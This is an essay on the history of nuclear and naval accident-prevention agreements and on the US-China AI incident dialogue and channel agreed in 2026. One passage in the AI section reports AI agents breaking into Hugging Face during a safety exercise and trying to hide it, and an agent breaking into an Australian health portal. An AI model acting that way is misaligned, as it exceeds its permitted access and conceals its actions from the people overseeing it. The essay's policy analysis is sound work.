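A popular agreement can ease public pressure while an arms race continues. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The ban removed most of the radioactive fallout that had brought protesters into the streets, and the two superpowers then went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. The ban was not an accident-prevention agreement, but it had the popular appeal that would worry a sceptic.

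The four agreements were less suited to this purpose. Few people campaigned for rules about destroyers, and the navies deliberately avoided publicity. The hotline was popular, but general and complete disarmament, the larger plan it might have displaced, was making no progress in 1963. The two sides did not limit MIRVs in 1970 because each wanted to protect its own prospects, and it is hard to believe that the delegates would have banned them without the parallel discussion of accident reports. In the 1980s the Reagan administration offered modest communication measures while a large movement demanded a nuclear freeze, which looks more like substitution. But the same administration then signed the INF Treaty, which made the deepest cut up to then.

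The reply cannot be complete, because nobody knows what the public would have demanded without these reassurances. But accident-prevention agreements at least did not make arms limits impossible, since the two kinds of agreement twice came within months of each other.

### Did one lead to the other?

Some supporters instead hoped that small agreements would lead to larger ones. Kennedy presented the hotline as a first step, and Shevardnadze called the risk reduction centers a prelude to arms cuts.

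On the calendar they seem to have been right:

| Date | Accident prevention | Arms limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 1971 | | Outline of a deal on missile defenses and offensive missiles |
| 30 September 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | |
| 25 and 26 May 1972 | INCSEA | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement |
| 15 September 1987 | Agreement on risk reduction centers | |
| 8 December 1987 | | INF Treaty |

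The two governments signed the Accidents Measures Agreement eight months before the first limits on strategic weapons, but four months after the breakthrough in the weapons talks, the outline of May 1971. There is no evidence in the record that success in the accident working group had changed Kissinger's or Dobrynin's position. The Moscow summit set the deadline for INCSEA.

In 1987 the accident-prevention agreement again came first and was again only loosely connected to the arms treaty. Negotiations on missiles in Europe had begun in 1981, six years before the talks on the centers. They succeeded mainly because Gorbachev agreed in February 1987 to settle the missile issue separately from the dispute over Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space. When Shevardnadze came to Washington that September to sign the agreement on the centers, he and Shultz also announced that they had agreed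 in principle on the INF Treaty. Both agreements came out of the same improvement in relations, and the one on the centers was ready sooner.

The hotline is the strongest evidence against the idea that accident-prevention agreements are a first step toward arms limits. In the nine years between the 1963 hotline memorandum and the first limits on strategic weapons, the Americans nearly doubled their strategic warheads and the Soviets quadrupled theirs. The invasion of Afghanistan later stopped the ratification of SALT II but not the naval reviews under the Incidents at Sea agreement, so the smaller agreements did not protect the larger ones when relations worsened either.

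Small successes may still have helped in ways that are hard to document. Officials who had drafted a notification with their Soviet counterparts knew whom to talk to and how long a reply from Moscow would take, and by 1987 some of them had been doing this work for many years. This experience is useful to any negotiator, but it did not determine whether the leaders wanted arms limits.

The influence we can document went from arms control to accident prevention. The SALT talks produced the working groups of 1970, and the INF Treaty gave the risk reduction centers most of their work.

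## The agreements after the Cold War, and the attempt to repeat them with China

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Russia took over its side of the accident-prevention agreements. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers continued to handle notifications under arms treaties. FAS counts 15,000 notifications in 1997 in support of 20 agreements, more than eight times the number in 1988. Only some of these passed between Washington and Moscow, because by then the American center had links with more than a hundred countries, and agreements such as the chemical weapons ban had many members.

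START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons, also improved the launch notices. Each side had to give notice whenever it used a long-range missile to put something into space, and each notice had to name the type of missile (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026).

### September 2001 and October 2016

On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the military's normal communications with Moscow, according to *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, a *Time* article by Hammer (2023). The United States was raising its forces to DEFCON 3, and officials feared this would alarm the Russians. The State Department's arms control center still had its line to the Russian defense ministry. Its staff reported the new alert level and added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

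In October 1973 the United States had gone to the same alert level and had wanted the Soviet Union to worry. The 2001 message may have mattered less than the framed copy in the center's office suggests, since television was showing the reason for the alert all over the world. But it gave a Russian duty officer an official explanation to show his superiors, and sending it took the Americans almost no effort.

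In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed that their governments would also use the centers to question and warn each other about cyber incidents that seemed to threaten national security. That October the two foreign ministers signed an amendment to the 1987 agreement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Centers of Attention* reports that the centers had by then exchanged more than 5,000 notifications under New START, the successor to START, which had taken effect in February 2011. That is nearly 2,000 a year.

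The Americans used the channel to send a message about cyber interference on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. They had already publicly accused Russia of stealing and leaking Democratic Party emails. In the message, they warned Moscow against further interference and stated that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace.

Neither government had misread the other this time. The United States wanted to deter Russia, and it probably chose a nuclear channel to show how serious it was, much as Carter had used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The effect is hard to judge. The leaks continued until the election, but there is no evidence that Russian hackers changed any votes, which was what American officials had feared most.

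Notices also work less well for computer networks than for missiles. Satellites detect a launch within seconds or minutes and show where it came from. A network intrusion can stay hidden for months, its origin is open to dispute, and a government asked about it can deny everything.

### The warning center that never opened

In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The agreements on the centers had left each government to pass such notices on to its own crews.

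Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share what their warning systems detected, and in June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum on a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians would work there together around the clock. They would start by sharing data on launches of each other's long-range missiles, and later add shorter-range missiles and some launches by other countries. If a Norwegian rocket caused another scare, the Americans there could tell the Russians at once that American satellites had detected a single rocket rising from Norway and nothing from a submarine.

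The center never opened. The Bush administration, which took office in 2001, cared more about missile defense than about sharing warnings, and the two sides could not agree on funding, liability and taxes. Russia refused to carry out a companion agreement on launch notices while the United States went ahead with plans for missile defenses in Europe. The Obama administration tried again but gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

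Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined arrangements last and that broad, intrusive ones often fail. They base this on only a few cases, but the 1988 launch agreement did survive the same quarrel over missile defense. Neither government had much to gain by using it as leverage, since it required little more than notifying the other side a day before each launch.

### What ended in 2023 and 2026

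New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also provided for inspections and frequent notices about where missiles were and what had happened to them. Russia refused inspections as relations worsened, and Putin suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

Until then, the American center had received more than 1,000 Russian messages a year, overwhelmingly under New START, according to Hammer. The daily updates stopped, and in June the United States began withholding its own. Officials expected the Russian total to fall below a tenth of its 2019 level. But Russia kept its center staffed, and the operators continued to exchange routine messages.

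Experts differ on how much the loss of these notices matters for accidents. William Alberque told Hammer that fewer notices meant a higher risk of conflict. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, said the country had lost something but did not depend on notices alone to follow Russia's forces. Most of the lost notices concerned the number and movement of weapons, which would be of little use to a radar crew judging a doubtful signal. The loss therefore probably hurt arms limitation more than accident prevention.

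New START expired on 5 February 2026. Both governments had said they would respect its limits until then, and in September 2025 Putin offered to do so for another year. Trump praised the offer, but Washington never formally answered it, according to TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026). Asked whether the two sides had agreed to keep to the old terms, the White House spokeswoman replied, "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026).

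New START's expiry removed the last legal limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals, which had been under some limit for most of the time since 1972. It changed little for accident prevention, because the treaty's notices had stopped three years earlier. The TASS article quotes a Russian analyst who urged both sides to keep announcing missile launches and treated the announcements as part of New START. But the 1988 agreement also requires them, and it has no end date. A month after the expiry, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the launch agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Agreement With the US on Missile Launch Notices Is Working, Ryabkov Says* (2026).

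In November 2024 Russia even notified Washington before firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro during the war. The 1988 agreement covers only long-range missiles, so it arguably did not require the notice. The Russians evidently did not want American officers to wonder where the missile was going.

Outsiders cannot count the notices, but officials on both sides have said that they continue, and neither government has accused the other of stopping.

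| Arrangement between Washington and Moscow | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| New START limits on weapons | Expired 5 February 2026 |
| New START inspections and notices | Stopped by 2023; legal duty expired with the treaty |
| Launch notices (1988 agreement) | Continuing, by both governments' accounts |
| Notice of one major strategic exercise a year (1989 agreement) | In force |
| INCSEA | In force |
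| Joint Data Exchange Center | Never opened |
| Talks between senior military commanders | Broken off in 2021; both sides agreed to restore them in February 2026 |

### The navies after 1991

In 2012 American and Russian officers celebrated INCSEA's fortieth anniversary in Washington. Nobody planned a celebration for the fiftieth, in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, but neither government withdrew. The agreement renews itself every three years unless either government gives notice. Alberque and colleagues write that the yearly reviews have continued except in 1994, 2004 and 2014. They call the ten-year spacing a coincidence, though Russia's seizure of Crimea may explain the 2014 gap.

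The Americans had worked out during an earlier crisis why they should not skip a review. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they counted six violations in about a week by Soviet ships and aircraft around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy thought about postponing the May review in Moscow. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that a postponement would let the Soviets claim a breach and demand new negotiations, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow but turned down the usual lavish entertainment, as Winkler recounts.

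### Talks without rules: the MMCA

By the 1990s American ships and aircraft were also encountering Chinese ones. On 19 January 1998 the two countries' defense ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). It requires a yearly meeting, with working groups and special meetings when needed. It contains no rules or signals for captains or pilots.

An officer could therefore do less with a complaint under the MMCA than under INCSEA. If a destroyer aims its weapons radar at a rival's ship, an admiral at an INCSEA review can cite the article that forbids simulated attacks and ask his counterpart what he has done about the incident. At an MMCA meeting in 1998, he could only have said that the maneuver was dangerous. Both sides also had to approve the MMCA agenda, so either could keep an awkward incident off it.

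Accounts differ on which government didn't want to copy INCSEA. An adviser to the American delegation wrote in a U.S. Naval Institute article that the Americans kept "incidents at sea" out of the agreement's title because the phrase sounded like the Cold War. Alberque and colleagues say that China resisted the Soviet model because it implied hostility. Both may be true, since neither government wanted to call the other an enemy.

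### The collision of April 2001

On 23 March 2001 a Chinese frigate ordered an American survey ship, the *Bowditch*, to leave waters off China's Yellow Sea coast. On 1 April a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days.

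The MMCA had little part in ending the crisis. According to Pedrozo, who worked on the American side of the MMCA negotiations, the US ambassador negotiated the crew's release. The special MMCA meeting on the collision took place in Guam in September, five months later, and a working group discussed the collision again in Beijing in December.

The two governments were also arguing about different things. Washington said that the interception was unsafe and the flight lawful. Beijing said that American reconnaissance so close to its coast threatened its security. A coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore, an area called its exclusive economic zone. Most countries, including the United States, hold that foreign military ships and planes may operate there freely. China and a few others claim wider rights over the zone.

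Rules like INCSEA's might still have helped. China had evidently decided to challenge the patrols, but it presumably did not intend to lose a pilot and a plane. A rule on how fighters approach other aircraft could have made the collision less likely, even while the two governments disagreed about whether the EP-3 should have been there.

### Washington says no, then yes

In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship towing a long underwater listening cable. The crews of two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the cable and then stopped in front of the *Impeccable* to force it to halt. INCSEA's signals include one that warns other ships of towed equipment, but it would not have deterred crews who were trying to catch the cable.

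The incident led retired admirals and academics to call for an INCSEA with China. Pedrozo argued in 2012 that the United States should refuse. He wrote that most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. He also argued that the Soviet Union, unlike China, had wanted free use of the world's oceans as much as the United States did. He feared that an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and its share of the defense budget. Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the US Navy, had said in 2011 that the international collision rules were enough, and that asking for more would suggest the two navies could not operate within normal standards.

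Within about a year the United States changed its position, and at an MMCA session in 2012 it began to press for safety rules modeled on INCSEA. The Chinese objected, much as Roughead had, that such rules implied an adversarial relationship.

### The rules of 2014 and 2015

The Americans then worked through other channels. In April 2014, at a meeting in the Chinese port of Qingdao, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a code for unplanned encounters at sea. It uses many of the signals from the Soviet agreement.

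President Xi Jinping proposed talks on encounters in 2013, and after ten rounds the U.S. and Chinese defense ministries signed a memorandum in November 2014. Under it, ships should not simulate attacks by aiming guns, radars or torpedo tubes at each other. An annex added rules for aircraft in September 2015. A second memorandum, on giving notice of major military activities, left each side free to decide what to announce.

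| | INCSEA | MMCA | Memorandum on encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1972 | 1998 | 2014, with air rules in 2015 |
| Parties | The two governments | The two defense ministries | The two defense ministries |
| Rules for crews | Yes | None | Yes, but not binding |
| Signals | Own list | None | The Pacific navies' code |
| Regular meetings | Yearly review between navies | Yearly meeting and working groups | Reviewed at MMCA meetings |

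On paper, the United States now had most of the same kinds of agreements with China as it had with Russia. But according to Alberque and colleagues, China refused to apply the rules in parts of the South China Sea where it claims sovereignty, which is where American and Chinese ships are most likely to clash. China also does not apply the Pacific code to its coast guard.

### Calls by appointment

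The United States and China set up a link between their presidents in 1998 and a telephone line between their defense ministries in 2008. Each side gives 48 hours' notice before using the defense line, except in an emergency. In 2015 the ministries added a format for crisis notifications, and the governments opened lines for space and cyber incidents.

A text on the Moscow hotline can arrive whether or not the other side wants to talk. The defense line with China is a telephone link, so someone has to accept the call. Many American attempts to use it failed, partly because the Communist Party insists on political control of any direct contact with the Americans. China first initiated a call on the line in 2019.

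### August 2022

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling talks between military commanders, the yearly defense policy talks and the MMCA meetings.

The Pentagon thinks China treats military contacts as a way to reward or punish the United States, not as useful in themselves. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Beijing had repeatedly broken off agreed contacts over the previous two decades, usually over Taiwan. The United States did something similar when Weinberger delayed the naval review in 1985, but that delay lasted six months, while the MMCA meetings stopped for twenty months.

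The article suggests that the form of the agreements explains part of the difference. INCSEA was an accord between governments, whereas the Chinese defense ministry signed the MMCA on its own behalf and stops the meetings when the central government tells it to. This explanation is plausible but probably not decisive, because Moscow could also have ordered its admirals to stay home after 1979 and chose not to.

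### The balloon

In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across North America. The United States called it a surveillance craft, while China said it was a civilian airship blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defense ministry later said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

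The call would not have prevented the balloon's shootdown, and the two foreign ministries had already been in touch about it. But over the next eight days American fighters shot down three more unidentified objects over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. These were probably harmless and had nothing to do with China. If one had been a Chinese military aircraft, the two defense chiefs would have had no working contact when they most needed it.

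Nothing suggests that the line was broken, so the episode was a poor test of the equipment. The Chinese government declined the call because it decided that answering would look like accepting what the Americans had done. Moscow rejected Carter's protest over Afghanistan in writing, without having to put a minister on the telephone.

### What resumed

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to reopen military channels, and a call on the defense line followed in December. The MMCA talks resumed in April 2024, and the two sides have met twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A working group on crisis communications, which first met in 2020, resumed in October 2024.

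The meetings continued after Trump returned to office. US and Chinese officers met in April 2025 and again that November in Hawaii, where they reviewed typical encounters between their ships and planes, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) describes that meeting as part of carrying out what the two leaders had agreed.

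The crisis communications group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The yearly MMCA meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The officers reviewed how both sides had applied the rules for encounters and agreed on topics for 2027, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. All of these channels were working in late 2026. But the two leaders were on unusually good terms, and since 2023 China has not had to decide whether to keep the channels open during a serious quarrel over Taiwan.

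China has also avoided an agreement with the United States on launch notices, though it signed one with Russia in 2009. It may fear that notices would let American intelligence know when to watch, or draw attention to how many missiles it tests. In September 2024 it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980 and reportedly told the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand beforehand. Giving notice that time did not oblige China to do so for later launches.

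In August 2026 the United States and forty other countries called for a day's notice of all launches of long-range missiles and space rockets. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as unrealistic and muddled. It said the demand was meant for countries without an agreement to exchange launch notices, not for Russia, which already exchanged them with Washington, according to Lenta.ru's *Russia's Reaction to the US Proposal to Report Missile Launches Becomes Known* (2026). Lenta.ru didn't name those countries, but China fits the description. At a three-way summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

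### Safer patrols or no patrols

American officials consider their patrols lawful and want both sides to agree on how pilots and captains should behave when they meet, to prevent another mistake like the one in 2001. After the Shanghai talks, the American command in the Pacific said operators had discussed reducing unsafe and unprofessional incidents.

Beijing sees the American patrols themselves as the danger, and on this view the surest way to prevent collisions is for the Americans to stay away. Agreeing on how an American reconnaissance plane should fly past Hainan comes close to accepting its right to fly there. Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese navy's statement on the May 2026 meeting says good communication helps frontline troops act professionally, and also opposes "close-in reconnaissance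 and harassment".

Chinese officials also worry that the Americans will take more risks if they feel safer, which is Glenn Snyder's old argument. American patrols give this argument little support, since they were routine long before there were any rules. But Beijing may have another reason to be wary of rules. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the region, said in 2023 that he believed Chinese crews had orders to be aggressive so that American and allied forces would leave. If he is right, China benefits from the danger and would lose by accepting rules that removed it. The Soviet admirals, by contrast, gave up harassing carriers because they wanted fewer collisions, as the Americans did.

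This is an American reading of Chinese motives, and it does not explain why Xi proposed the talks that led to the 2014 rules, or why Chinese officers still review those rules with the Americans every year. Beijing probably wants to keep up the pressure while avoiding another death like the one in 2001. That would explain why it accepts non-binding rules but rejects their use in the waters it cares about most.

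Publicity makes agreement harder. The American and Soviet navies kept their complaints private, so an admiral could admit that a pilot was at fault. The United States and China now publish their accusations, often with video, and the Chinese navy criticizes American patrols in its public statements about the talks. A Chinese admiral would find it very hard to admit the same.

China's interests could change as its fleet grows. When Pedrozo wrote, the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none in service. China now has three, and the farther they sail, the more they will depend on the freedom to operate off other countries' coasts. The Soviet Union accepted innocent passage for warships in 1989, after it had built a navy that needed the same right elsewhere.

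## AI incident agreements between the United States and China, 2018 to December 2026

Researchers proposed accident-prevention measures for AI well before the United States and China discussed any. *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 paper by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security, argued that the American military would sometimes lose control of the technologies it was racing to build, and that it should plan for such accidents with its opponents as well as its allies.

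### Borrowing from the Cold War

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of CNAS worried that governments afraid of falling behind might put military AI into service without enough testing, and that machines on both sides might react to each other faster than commanders could follow. They proposed an international agreement, modeled on INCSEA, on incidents involving autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles. They also suggested marking such machines, keeping them out of agreed areas, and promising that people would always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

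INCSEA's methods would need some adapting for uncrewed boats. The Soviet admiral who admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules could promise to punish the pilot. An admiral in charge of uncrewed boats would have to promise to change the software, and the other navy could judge whether he had done so only by watching how the boats behaved afterwards.

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures for the large general-purpose models that companies were starting to sell. The participants discussed six kinds of measure:

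- crisis hotlines;
- sharing information about incidents;
- publishing descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it;
- labeling content that AI has produced;
- joint exercises and joint attempts to find a model's weaknesses;
- sharing test data and results.

The first two come from the Cold War. The others depend mostly on companies, which the participants pointed out build most of these models. The governments that promised in 1971 to report nuclear accidents owned the weapons themselves, whereas a government that promises to report an AI accident has to learn of it from a private company first.

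A 2025 article on the legal website Lawfare used the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement to argue for similar arrangements on AI. Copying both makes sense because the 1971 agreement created a duty to use the hotline.

Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, preferred a more recent model. Their paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (2026), proposed a standing series of meetings informed by the MMCA, the maritime talks that the United States and China have held since 1998. They argued that the two governments can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some use in them. They also wanted the meetings to start before a crisis.

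The MMCA is only a partly encouraging example, because China suspended the talks for twenty months from 2022, and the talks did little to end the crisis of April 2001. A standing dialogue could agree on what counts as an AI incident and get officials used to dealing with each other, but someone would still have to send an urgent message during an incident.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the governments' separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the meeting as "setting up the table", with no concrete outcome.

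On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, one of the promises on Horowitz and Scharre's list. The promise didn't require either side to change its announced plans, since neither had said it would let a machine decide, and neither could inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

It also left out the most likely way for AI to contribute to an accidental war. If an army used AI to sort signals from its satellites, the program could mistake sunlight on clouds for missiles, as the Soviet warning system did in 1983. A president who then ordered a launch would keep human control over the decision but base it on false information.

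The Geneva talks had no successor for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap remarkable given how fast AI was advancing and how many incidents it was causing.

### Talks agreed in May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

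American officials were then worried about Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic. The Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI. He also said he did not think there would be any talks if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In his view, the United States would write its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

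That is an unusual version of the relative-gains argument, since Bessent treated the American lead as what allowed Washington to talk. Beijing has reason to be suspicious of it, because it implies that the rules will favor the country that is ahead. Some Chinese experts supported the talks anyway because they thought the talks served China's own interests. One of them, Teng, told China Daily, a state newspaper, in June that Washington and Moscow had reduced nuclear risks together while competing fiercely. He said China and the United States could do the same on subjects including crisis communication, safety testing, and attacks by non-state groups.

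The choice of officials was a problem from the start. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from the Asia Society, an American institute, warned that the two leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each government had agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and act on what they learned.

By July the two governments were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cites Reuters, describes the meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump.

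### The incidents of summer 2026

That July, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, cited both cases when it explained why the United States and China wanted an emergency link.

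Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the September meeting was in preparation by 21 July, so these incidents alone do not explain the talks. They better explain the second part of the September agreement, the incident channel, which was not among the results Beijing announced in May. The incidents also added to public pressure on both governments. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the agreement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation.

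Both incidents involved American agents. Hugging Face is an American company and the Australian portal belonged to an American ally, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is reported to have suspected the other of either attack. The incidents showed that a company could lose control of its agents, a failure closer to the accidents covered by the 1971 agreement than to the collisions covered by INCSEA. A government that found foreign AI agents in its hospitals or power stations would have to decide very quickly whether this was an accident or an attack.

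### Two texts for one agreement

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the new AI dialogue in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry stressed that the dialogue took place under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *Commerce Ministry: China and the US Held Their First Dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Bessent had focused on creating the channel, according to Berkowitz's Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

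Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes AI as its seventh item.

| | The White House | The Chinese government |
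|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| State of the talks | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

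The two lists match closely enough that officials must have negotiated the sentences together. The visible difference is the name for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake, and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese list keeps "AI". The disagreement is harmless as long as both governments mean the same systems, but it could matter if an official later argued that an ordinary program that had caused damage was not "super intelligence".

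Both governments promised a channel for "incidents", but neither said what kind of incidents it would cover or when it would open. The announcement is far less detailed than the 1963 memorandum and annex that established the Cold War hotline, to which some commentators compared it. It is more comparable to the Soviet delegate's acceptance of the hotline in principle on 5 April 1963. Negotiators took eleven more weeks to produce a text, and the line opened ten weeks after that. By that timetable, the AI channel was not yet late at the beginning of December.

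Trump made clear that the agreement did not mean restraint. He told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He said the United States led by a year or more. Asked in effect how much he would share, he answered, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

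Beijing also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. It was still unfinished in early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cites a report that officials in Washington disagreed about it. The memorandum would cover ships, aircraft and commanders, so it would be separate from the AI channel.

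### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In New York, Bessent explained the American aims to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group that promotes contacts between the two countries. He said nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences on AI. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

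He also listed more tasks for the dialogue than the September texts had. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of the technology. He said the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to "serious" incidents, a word that appears in neither September text. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models.

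The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix's *Bessent: US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" in Talks With China at APEC* (2026) reports that he called for cooperation as the main theme of the relationship and for careful management of differences. It reports no remarks from him about an AI channel.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit of Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the systems should not act on their own in major military actions, and called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

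The Chinese account supports Bessent only in part. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and keep the technology "under human control". This wording applies to AI in general and contains no specific military commitment. Centrum.cz's *An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death* (2026), a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described.

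Bessent may have accurately reported a real conversation, but the two governments could easily remember it differently, and they would have no text to consult if they disputed what Trump and Xi agreed. The 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published accounts of it with the same meaning.

Even Bessent's version of the promise would need definitions, because an officer could be involved in an operation by approving all of it in advance or by confirming each target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure in a war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone had defined which decisions were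 reserved for people.

### The round of 27 November

The United States and China had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next AI dialogue, according to *China-US AI Dialogue Takes the Stage* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Their teams had been settling the agenda and participants, partly online, and were again working within the trade talks. In an opinion piece for the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, *What the China-US AI Dialogue Should Discuss Next*, Abiri (2026) suggested that the delegates discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

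As of 4 December, no English or Chinese publication had reported that the delegates met. They may have met quietly, but that is a little less likely because Chinese state media reported the September round at once and the Commerce Ministry described it within days. A postponement would be easy to explain, since the two leaders were about to meet for the fourth time that year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

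### Chips, minerals and tariffs

The two governments were also making several moves against each other in the same two weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | The US Commerce Department tightens China's access to advanced AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 24 November | China extends the suspension of its ban on selling certain minerals to the United States, but only for two months |
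| 25 November | Washington announces plans for new tariffs, with a rate of 20 percent for China |
| 27 November | Reported date of the next AI dialogue |

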